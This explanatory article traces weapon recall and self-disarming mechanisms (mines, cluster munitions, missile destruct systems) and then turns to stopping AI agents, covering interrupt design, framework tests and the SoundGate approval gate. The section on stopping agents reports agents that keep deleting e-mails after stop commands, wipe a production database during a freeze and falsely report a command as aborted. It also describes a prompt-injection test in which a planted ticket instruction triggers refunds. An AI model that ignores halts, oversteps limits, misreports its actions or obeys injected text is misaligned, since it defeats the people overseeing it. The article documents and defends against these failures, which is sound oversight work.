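Jamming defeats a recall because most weapons continue unless they receive a signal to stop. Designers can reverse this by making the weapon stop unless it receives a signal to continue. From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command used this rule for nuclear bombers. Crews that took off on warning of an attack flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to proceed. Jamming could have prevented such an attack but not caused one. The small weapons that China's delegate described in Geneva work the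 same way, switching themselves off when they lose their connection.

An enemy with a good jammer, however, can defeat every weapon built this way. In Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily, some drones unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, which lets the operator keep the picture and control for as far as the cable reaches. Others carry software that locks onto the image of the target and completes the approach after the radio link fails. The software makes the attack harder to jam but also harder to call off, because the commit point moves from just before impact back to the moment the link drops.

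### Ballistic missiles without a recall order

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, which would be ample time to send a recall or destruct order. But operational American missiles of this type have no receiver for such an order, and as far as outsiders know, neither do those of other countries.

A ballistic missile cannot be called back after launch because its motors burn for only the first few minutes, and its warheads then coast through space with no engine to bring them back. A command to destroy the missile or its warheads would be possible, and arms-control advocates have proposed one for decades to guard against accidental or unauthorized launches.

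The main objection is that an enemy could steal or forge the order and destroy a country's missiles in flight. Even a suspicion that this was possible would weaken deterrence. A receiver connected to explosives could also malfunction and destroy a missile that its owner meant to use. Another objection is that leaders who believed they could take back a launch might fire sooner and on weaker evidence.

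Cryptography addresses part of the security objection, since governments already rely on codes to prevent unauthorized launches. Giving each missile its own destruct code would also limit the damage from a single stolen one. But all the receivers would probably share a design, and a flaw in it could disable the whole force during an enemy attack. Supporters of a destruct order worry more about a single mistaken launch, which could kill millions of people and start a nuclear war. The two sides disagree largely about which of these unlikely disasters is more probable, and there is very little evidence to settle the question.

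For test flights, engineers fit the missile with a destruct system made up of radio receivers, batteries and explosive charges, with duplicates so that a single fault does not disable it. A safety officer watches the missile's track on a screen and compares it with limits set before the flight. If the missile strays outside them, the officer sends a coded order, and the charges split open the motor casing, which ends the thrust. On November 1, 2023, the US Air Force ended the test flight of an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after a fault.

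The objections are much weaker in a test. An enemy gains little by forging the order, a false order wastes one unarmed missile, and a missile that goes off course may threaten people in the testers' own country.

### Mines that disarm themselves at sea

Sea mines raised the problem of disarming without a command long before missiles existed, because the people who laid a mine usually could not reach it again. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking ships after the war ended. In 1907, governments responded with Hague Convention VIII, which bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target.

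A drifting mine needs a timer to disarm it, but an anchored mine can rely on its mooring. Tension in the cable holds a switch in the armed position. If the cable snaps, the switch moves and the mine can no longer fire. The mine is dangerous only while something keeps it armed. Leases in computing apply the same idea to software by granting authority that lapses unless someone renews it.

The convention had serious gaps. Countries without mines of the required type had to convert their stock as soon as possible, but with no deadline. The rules applied in a war only if every country fighting in it was a party, so according to the law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have never strictly applied in any war. The rules also effectively do not cover modern influence mines, which can react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without contact. The article still concludes that the convention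 influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### A thousand mines on land

The main rules on self-disarming land mines are in the CCW's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II. It defines the same three mechanisms that the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons lists. Self-deactivation, unlike self-neutralization, works by irreversibly exhausting a component the mine needs, such as a battery.

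Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must have both a self-destruction mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must have both too, unless the mines are in a marked area that troops monitor and fence off from civilians. Those troops must clear the mines before they abandon the area, unless they hand it over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on how often those mechanisms may fail.

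A technical annex limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Together, the self-destruction mechanism and the backup must leave no more than one in 1,000 activated mines able to function as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them activate. The annex permits up to 100 to remain after 30 days, but only one may still function after 120 days. If the self-destruction mechanism leaves the full 100, the backup has to stop at least 99 of them:

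0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one mine in 1,000.

The 0.01 is the backup's failure rate among mines that have failed to self-destruct, which can be much higher than its failure rate among all mines. Suppose the backup fails in 10 of the 1,000 mines, or 1%. If the two mechanisms fail independently, about one of those ten mines will also be among the 100 that did not self-destruct, so the army just meets the limit. But a hard landing might damage both mechanisms in the same mines. All ten backup failures could then be among the 100, leaving ten working mines, or ten times the limit, even though neither mechanism has failed more often than before.

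The backup therefore has to fail for different reasons from the primary mechanism, which is why a battery is a good choice. Self-destruction requires a working timer, a working circuit and a detonator that explodes on command, whereas a mine that fires electrically deactivates when it runs out of power. Some faults that prevent self-destruction, such as the battery dying early, also stop the mine from firing normally.

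A deactivated mine still contains explosives, and someone has to remove it. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices that can keep working after the mine has deactivated. Such a device goes off when someone tampers with the mine, so it could kill a deminer.

### Claimed and observed reliability

American officials have claimed far better performance than the protocol requires. According to a 2002 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon said that self-destruction was 99.99% reliable, that self-deactivation was more than 99.999% reliable, and that tests of almost 67,000 mines had left none live. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so at the claimed rate about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding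 1,977 that had failed to do so.

This figure needs some caution because the contractor reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, but US forces had recorded firing only 432. The Department of Defense said GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. GAO replied that the department had produced no alternative data and its own program manager had visited the clearance work and considered the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

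The numbers for the Gator, a mine scattered from aircraft, are more consistent. US forces dropped 116,770 Gators, and the contractor reported 1,046 duds. Even if all the rest in Kuwait and Iraq had worked, the failure rate would be about 0.9%, some 90 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. According to the Army's 1998 field manual, 2% to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

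These rates are well inside the protocol's 10% allowance, so a mine can fall far short of its advertised reliability and still comply. They are also weak evidence of how well the backup works, because a mine with a dead battery still counts as a dud. The contractor's former employees did not regard the duds as harmless, and told GAO that they had experienced what they thought were Gators exploding more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, possibly because of the desert heat.

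Cluster munitions show what can happen when a backup shares parts with the primary mechanism. These are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. The Israeli M85 submunition should explode when it hits the ground. If it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later. Manufacturers and governments claimed failure rates below 1%, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, found rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the weapon in 2006.

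The average failure rate across Lebanon may have been lower, because clearance teams reported only sites with unexploded submunitions. But the study also excluded shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rate. The M85 still performed much better than the older American submunitions used in the same war, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from self-destruction.

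The weakness in the M85's design is that its impact fuze and self-destruction mechanism depend on the same arming sequence and detonator. As the M85 falls, a ribbon unfurls and unscrews a striker, and a slide then moves the detonator into position. Neither mechanism can work until this sequence is complete. King and colleagues counted at least 20 possible faults in the sequence, any of which could disable both mechanisms.

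In Norway's 2006 tests, 130 of 9,408 submunitions did not explode through the impact fuze. In 95 of these, the arming sequence had stopped early, so the self-destruction mechanism could not operate. It worked in 26 of the other 35, or about 74%, but this prevented only one in five duds and lowered the overall failure rate from 1.38% to 1.11%.

Thirty-five is also a very small sample, even though the trial was large. The Norwegians fired onto hard gravel, where impact fuzes work well and rarely need a backup. On soft or overgrown ground, many more submunitions would have depended on self-destruction. The trial was therefore a much better test of the impact fuze than of the self-destruct backup.

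A submunition can explode even if it never finished arming. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling or transport, and 18 exploded.

Claims of high reliability can also change how people use a weapon. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that British forces in Iraq took less care with the M85 because they had been promised a low failure rate. A backup that is less reliable than soldiers believe may therefore do some harm, even if it is better than no backup.

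### Why most states chose bans

Most governments decided that self-disarming mechanisms were not enough for anti-personnel mines. In September 1997, little more than a year after the adoption of Amended Protocol II, they agreed on a treaty that bans these mines completely, including those that self-destruct. More than 160 states joined the treaty.

Part of the reason was that a mine set to self-destruct after 15 days cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while it is active. Another was that even a small failure rate leaves many dangerous mines when armies lay them in large numbers. If the 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War had only just met the protocol's limits, up to 11,800 could have remained after 30 days, and 118 could still have functioned after 120 days.

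Many governments also thought Amended Protocol II was too weak. It still allowed long-lived mines inside fenced areas, and states could postpone the self-destruction rules for up to nine years. A complete ban is easier to monitor, since an inspector who finds a stock of anti-personnel mines does not need to know how reliable their timers are.

The United States wanted exceptions to the ban on anti-personnel mines, including one for the self-destructing mines that it packs with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them. It did not get the exceptions and did not join the treaty. Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined either. The American argument had some merit, because a mine that lasts 15 days is less dangerous than one that lasts 30 years. Supporters of the ban thought self-destructing mines should instead be compared with using no anti-personnel mines at all.

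Negotiators took a similar approach to cluster munitions in 2008. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has 112 parties, exempts a weapon with explosive submunitions of this kind only if it has fewer than ten of them. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The M85 fails most of these requirements. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons and co-produced the study of the M85, says the study's findings informed the negotiations.

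The limit on numbers matters because even a good mechanism leaves some duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) compares 500 single-warhead missiles with 500 missiles that each carry 950 submunitions. At a hypothetical failure rate of 10%, the single-warhead missiles leave 50 duds and the cluster missiles leave 47,500. Even a 1% failure rate among all the submunitions used in Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds.

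European support for these bans has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on December 27, 2025, followed by Finland on January 10, 2026 and Poland on February 20. All five border Russia, which is not bound by the mine ban, and argued that they needed every available means of defense against it. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban treaty. The treaty has no procedure for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

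The five states that withdrew are still parties to Amended Protocol II. The figures in its technical annex made little practical difference to these states when the ban applied to them. Those figures are now the legal minimum for any anti-personnel mines that these states scatter, or lay by hand outside a marked and guarded area.

Some supporters of withdrawing from the cluster munitions ban argue that the technology has improved. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns for the ban, rejects the claims of this kind that Lithuania made in its notice of withdrawal. It maintains that no cluster munition on the market or in development would meaningfully change the conclusions about the M85. Showing otherwise would require results from soft ground and real combat, as well as from a gravel test range.

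### When an engagement exceeds its limits

American policy for autonomous weapons combines recall with automatic stopping. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

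A weapon needs a working link to ask an operator for input, so one that has lost contact must terminate the engagement. The 2012 version addressed lost links more directly for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It barred them from choosing new targets by themselves if communications failed, since semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected.

This rule is narrower than the duty to cancel or suspend an attack because it applies only when an engagement exceeds its limits on time or area. A bus carrying civilians could arrive while the weapon is still within both limits. The directive separately requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not require that someone be able to intervene in every attack, and the ICRC's position is stricter than the directive's.

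The directive is also internal policy, so the government can change it without a new law. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS argued for a broader definition that would treat the whole software-driven chain leading to a strike as a weapon system. That would make it less clear what a weapon has to stop when it terminates an engagement, because the software might still assign the same target to another drone after one is turned back.

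A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would mitigate those risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

The deadline was September 3. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon may have completed one without releasing it. Its plans for using autonomous weapons are moving faster than the revision. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for uncrewed and autonomous forces is due to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027.

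## Stopping an agent while it is acting

An enemy can jam the radio link to a weapon, but a person can usually reach an AI agent over an ordinary network connection, and sending an order to stop takes almost no time. The difficulties are noticing the problem early enough and ensuring that the order takes effect once it arrives.

### Noticing and deciding

People who delegate a task often have trouble seeing that it has gone wrong. In 38 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analyzed, users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. One person reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In 152 of the incidents, an error affected later actions or other people before anyone noticed it.

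A log written after an agent has acted can help investigators, but it gives nobody a chance to intervene. In one case, someone induced a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records by making the request look like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

People also pay less attention to a system that usually works. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months before a fatal crash. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on in the final trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite 13 visual and audible warnings. An office worker whose agent has paid suppliers correctly for a year probably watches it no more closely.

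Companies increasingly use automated monitors, often AI models themselves, to look for signs of trouble and alert a person, who must then decide what to do. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI staff who receive an alert must pause the agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule shortens the decision because staff who are still unsure must pause the agent instead of discussing it further.

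Thirty minutes may be quick enough for an intrusion that develops over days, but it is 200 times as long as the nine seconds in which a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. People would then decide in advance, when they define what counts as severe. Autonomous shutdown would be faster, but like a legal assessment made when a soldier activates a weapon, it relies on a forecast of what will go wrong.

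### Stop commands sent as words

Noticing a problem in time does not help if the agent ignores the order to stop. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent running on the OpenClaw software begin deleting the e-mails in her inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting e-mails until she reached her computer and terminated the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200.

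Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop an agent, override it or hand over to a human failed to restore control. In 17 of them, the agent was working with high autonomy. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it, and each visit had already cost money by the time the next one began. In an older case, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany started playing loud music at two in the morning while its owner was out. The owner could not turn it off by phone, and the music played until neighbors alerted the police, who got inside and unplugged the speaker.

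In these cases people could not stop the system through the interface they used to direct it. Wang and colleagues note that people usually stopped it in the end by physical or administrative means, such as a second device, an administrator or the police.

A stop command typed into a chat is only another message. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, some harnesses hold a message that arrives mid-turn until the turn ends, while others add it at the agent's next step. In a harness that waits, the model receives the command only after it has finished the work the person wanted to stop.

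Even a message that arrives at once works only if the model cooperates. In Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a halt sent as text stopped none of 40 runs with two OpenAI models and 80% of runs with a Google model. A stop enforced by the harness worked in all 120 runs. Limits set in advance have the same weakness if they are only instructions to the model. A company founder had told Replit's coding agent not to change anything during a freeze, but it deleted the production database.

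A more reliable design sends the stop signal to the harness instead of the model. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes such a design for agents that do scientific research. The stop is a yes-or-no value that the harness applies as soon as it arrives. The harness cuts off the model's output, sets a kill flag on the main agent and on every agent it has started, and interrupts tools that are still waiting.

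### What a halt has to reach

Sending a signal to the harness avoids having to persuade the model to stop, but an agent at work is more than one program. Axios points out that a company can switch off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Stops that work can also be too broad. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. Some newer products let operators choose how much to stop. The Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account.

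A harness that checks for a stop order only once per step can start another tool after the order has arrived. Resham Joshi, who wrote *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* after building a harness called Crewroom, recommends checking before every tool and every new request to the model. The harness should also withdraw any open approval requests. If one stays on the screen and someone clicks "Allow" after the stop, the step may still run.

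Tools that are already running are harder to stop. Joshi interrupted Crewroom during a 30-second command, and it immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". But in all three trials the command ran to the end and took full effect. The false report could itself cause harm, because a person who believes that a payment never went out may well send it again.

Forcing a tool to stop immediately has its own risks. If a program transfers money by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another, killing the program between the two steps leaves the money missing from both accounts. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, avoids forced termination for this reason. Its agents use cooperative cancellation, which means they pause at checkpoints between actions, where their code looks for a stop order.

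Cooperative cancellation leaves data in better order, but it takes effect only when the code reaches a checkpoint. A tool that is busy for ten minutes may not check for a stop order until it has finished. Some tools cannot receive one, and *Agentao* (2026), another harness, passes cancellations only to the tools that support them. A person who presses one stop button may therefore stop some of an agent's tools but not others, with no indication of which are still running.

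### Testing the stop controls

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the approval requests and the cancel function. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. Khan set out four conditions:

- While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
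- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- After the person learns that the run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more takes effect.

Framework makers do not formally promise to meet these conditions. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing a whole workflow. A violation therefore means that the software behaves differently from what a user would reasonably expect, and some makers may consider that behavior intentional.

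Khan's tests used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework and not from a model's unpredictability. For each possible failure, Khan wrote the smallest program that could reveal it, with ordinary functions making the choices that a model would normally make. Instead of sending an e-mail or making a payment, the program wrote a line in a log at the point where the real action would have become irrevocable. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, so each test had a yes-or-no answer.

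Khan tested six frameworks. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test.

| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
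| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the timeout is reported |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan considers the failure during approval pauses the most serious and calls it a sibling leak. Agents often take several actions in parallel within one step. When one action needs approval, the framework pauses only that branch, and an action on a neighboring branch goes ahead. The neighboring action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject the plan, so even an immediate rejection comes too late to prevent it.

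To find out when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. The approval request thus reliably holds back whatever depends on it, but not parallel actions in the same step.

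LangGraph can repeat actions after a pause because it restarts the paused step from the beginning. If a step makes a payment and then pauses for approval, granting the approval causes a second payment. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by recording completed work.

Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the tool runs, which most users never see. In the three Python frameworks where Khan could make the comparison, cancelling stopped a tool that shared the main program's thread and regularly handed back control, but the same tool kept running when it was on a separate thread. JavaScript has no such distinction, and in LangGraph.js the tool kept running after the cancellation.

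The frameworks differed most over time limits. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had taken effect, so the user also waited past the deadline. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and actions took effect after it expired. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. This is a good solution, because relying on a control that doesn't work is more dangerous than not having it.

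More reliable software fixes only part of the problem. Temporal, a system that many companies use to run long business processes, records every completed step and did not repeat actions in Khan's tests. But parallel actions still took effect during a pause, and some actions took effect after a cancellation or timeout. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation.

### How often models trigger the leak

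These tests show what the frameworks allow, but a sibling leak also requires a model to request several actions at once. Khan tested for such leaks with four models on three tasks, running each task 100 times per model in LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), a consequential action took effect while the run was waiting for approval.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
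| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The conditions made leaks likely. Khan had written ten tasks for an earlier experiment and chose the three most prone to the problem. The tools returned prepared answers, and none of the models is among today's most capable. The workflow also put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so once a model requested that action together with a harmless lookup, a leak was almost guaranteed, and one occurred every time. Judging by the random workflows, attaching the approval directly to the consequential action would have prevented this particular leak. The 18% therefore indicates how often these models combined actions on these tasks, not how often companies lose control of their agents.

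Khan found a very different result on ordinary tasks when he recorded the tool requests of GPT-4o and Claude in τ-bench, a standard benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a retailer and an airline. Over 431 turns with tool use, the models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information first and then act one step at a time, although GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 sets. Claude never did so.

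Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the structure of the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs of two independent actions each, such as releasing software and notifying colleagues, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual, as the benchmark's own solutions require at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

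An attacker can also create the conditions for a leak. Khan gave four models a customer-support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Across all four models, this happened in 121 runs, and in every one the refund went out while the system was still waiting for approval.

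There is less evidence from actual use. Khan found 13 public reports of failed stop controls in the frameworks' issue trackers, including repeated actions and cancelled work that continued. None described a parallel action taking effect while a person was deciding. Users may not have recognized the cause, or the problem may be rare so far. For now, it is best regarded as a serious defect that usually stays hidden because of how the models behave, and a company has no guarantee that its next model will behave the same way.

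### A gate at the commit point

A framework can handle parallel actions in three ways when one of them needs approval. It can make the others wait, which loses the speed of working in parallel. It can let them go ahead, which is the leak. Or it can let all the branches continue but require each consequential action to get permission immediately before it takes effect. Khan built SoundGate to do the last. A framework could include such a check itself, but Khan made SoundGate a separate program so that a company can use it with several frameworks without waiting for their makers to fix them.

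Developers put a short piece of code, called a wrapper, around each tool that can affect the outside world. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends the gate a request that identifies the run, names the action with a key such as "pay invoice 1047", and states whether a person must approve it. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
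2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The tool acts only if the gate releases the action. When a person approves a held action, the gate releases it once. When a person cancels the run, the gate discards all the actions it is holding for that run and refuses any that arrive later. A thread accidentally left running may continue computing, but it can no longer carry out actions such as sending a payment.

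The first check is an example of a fence, a check at the commit point that refuses every action whose authority has been withdrawn. A fence makes stopping much easier because nobody has to find and kill every process before the stop takes effect. The processes can end later, at a point that leaves the data consistent.

The second check depends on well-chosen keys. If a restarted step gives the same payment a new key, the gate may release the payment again. If two payments share a key, the gate blocks the second. This would happen to a company that builds keys from the supplier's name and the amount if it owed one supplier the same sum twice. The blocked payment is inconvenient, but it is visible and easier for a clerk to correct than a double payment.

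With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. It also blocked every violation that Khan had found in the six frameworks and let approved actions through. The gate is a small program, but it was still hard to get right. Randomized tests of an early version exposed a bug that could release the same action twice. Model checking, which explores every possible order of events in small cases, then found an error in how the gate recorded late rejections.

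The gate adds very little delay compared with the rest of an agent's work. In 20 retail conversations from τ-bench, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each consequential action and at most 3.3 milliseconds. The conversations typically lasted 37 to 38 seconds with or without it. The sample was small, with only 20 such actions, and the gate refused none of them. The test approved every action automatically, so the figures exclude the time a person would need to decide.

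More protection makes the gate slower. In Khan's load tests, the typical delay was 7 to 11 milliseconds when the gate wrote each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash could not erase it. When Khan ran three copies of the gate and simulated the network delay between distant data centers, a single request took about 21.5 milliseconds. Either delay would be hard to notice in a payment that waits for a person.

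### No way around the gate

The gate can stop only the actions that pass through it, so every action with an outside effect must go through it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. A company that puts a gate in front of its payment tool gains little if the agent can also log in to the bank's website and pay from there.

The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one is a larger job. If a developer misses a tool, it keeps working normally, so nobody learns that the gate doesn't cover it until after a stop has failed.

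An administrator can expose the mistake by using the operating system to restrict the agent's tools so that they can open network connections only to the gate. A tool without a wrapper then fails the first time anyone uses it, so the developer learns that the wrapper is missing before an emergency. Khan tested this with five of the frameworks, and the restrictions blocked the unprotected connections while the gate continued to work. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions, because blocking the network does not affect them.

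*enclawed* cites complete mediation, the principle that every action must be checked, as a reason for its cooperative checkpoints. But a checkpoint alone does not ensure this, because the agent's code has to call it and can act unchecked wherever that call is missing. This is a strong argument for putting the checkpoint in a separate program that is the agent's only route to the outside world.

The gate also creates a new point of failure. If it breaks down, the wrappers refuse all consequential actions until it is running again. This is usually the right choice for payments, although an outage on payday could delay salaries. An action can also stall because a person never answers the approval request. Khan's solution is a timer that rejects the action after a set period.

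Even with complete mediation, the gate cannot recall an action it has released. If a person approves a card payment and changes their mind while the request is traveling to the bank, the gate cannot stop the payment. Some transactions also have more than one commit point. A hotel may first reserve an amount on a guest's card and collect it later, and each step needs its own permission. If the gate refuses the collection, the reservation remains.

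### Two parallel transfers

In the example of the 40 suppliers, 12 payments have settled by two o'clock, 18 are in the payment service's queue, and the sub-agents are preparing the last ten. Suppose one sub-agent prepares the transfers to suppliers 31 and 32 in parallel. The developer put the approval request on the branch for supplier 31 and assumes it will pause both branches.

The framework sends the finance manager a request to approve the transfer to supplier 31, and the screen shows that the run is waiting. Meanwhile the money for supplier 32 leaves the account. The manager reads the e-mail about the fraudulent list, rejects the request and believes that both payments have been stopped, but the thieves have already received the one for supplier 32, their thirteenth.

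If the company uses a gate and marks every instant transfer as needing approval, the gate holds both payments. When the manager rejects the first and cancels the run, the gate drops the second and blocks the other eight as they arrive. But if the company had marked only the transfer to supplier 31, the gate would have released the one to supplier 32 without approval. A gate holds only the marked actions and lets the rest of the run continue, so the company still has to mark the right ones.

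The hold matters more than the fence here. As the time budget showed, even an instant stop would come too late for the last ten transfers. A hold keeps them from leaving until the manager has decided, however long that takes. But it doesn't show the manager that the list is fraudulent, and a manager who clicks "approve" ten times before opening the e-mail still loses the same ten payments.

This gate cannot stop the 18 queued payments, because it released the instructions when the sub-agents sent them to the payment service.

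## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

A task can leave behind more than queued payments when its agents stop. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use "carrier" for anything that can keep a task's authority in effect. Carriers can outlast the processes that created them. These include sub-agents, credentials that an agent has given to other programs, queued jobs, timers, and reservations such as a hold on a hotel guest's card.

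Credentials are an especially common way to pass on authority. An agent usually proves its permission with a token, a string of characters attached to each request, and an orchestrator can give each of its sub-agents a token too. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) killed an orchestrator while five worker agents were using tokens valid for an hour. The workers made 175 tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired.

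### Weak evidence that a task is over

Someone can try to end a task by killing its process, revoking its token, or sending a cancellation and waiting for the acknowledgement, but further actions may still follow any of these steps.

A process exiting shows only that one program has ended, as Deochake's workers illustrate. When a token is revoked, the server that issued it stops honoring it. But the agent may already have used the token to obtain another one, or to schedule a job that will run without checking the token again. Some services also verify tokens without contacting the issuer. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), tokens verified this way are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. Checking with the issuer every time solves this but delays each request.

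Cancelling a task does not necessarily revoke its tokens either. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate work, addresses the case where a worker still holds a valid token after the user cancels the task.

An acknowledgement is also weak evidence that the work has stopped. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server can run a long job as a task and let the agent check on it. MCP's *Tasks* specification requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may carry on and even finish normally. The program that requested the cancellation may delete its record of the task immediately, in which case it never learns what happened. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes cancellation in the July 2026 release as non-guaranteed.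 According to Zhu and Wang, Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for handing tasks from one agent to another, also treats cancellation as an attempt.

Both protocols therefore make cancellation cooperative. This is reasonable, because a remote server may have passed the commit point before the request arrives, so no protocol can guarantee a stop. Cooperative cancellation works well enough for managing tasks, but a company that needs to know that no more money will leave its account needs better evidence.

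All three measures together may still not be enough. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives an acknowledgement of its cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into, say, a purchase.

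### Retiring the root authorization

Zhu and Wang proposed a solution in September 2026 that starts from the root authorization, the original grant from which an agent's later permissions and sub-tasks derive. Their protocol aims at "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which the retired root can cause no new effects through any registered service. It has five main steps:

1. A ledger permanently marks the current version of the root authorization as retired. At the same moment, it fixes a list of the services and channels that work under this root can reach, and of the messages already sent.
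2. The issuer of permissions refuses every further request to grant, widen or pass on authority under the retired version.
3. Each provider on the list installs a fence at its own commit point. From then on it refuses anything that relies on the retired version, and it issues a receipt for each outstanding effect that it accepted earlier.
4. The coordinator accounts for messages in transit. Each must have exactly one outcome: a receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
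5. A verifier combines the providers' signed statements and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

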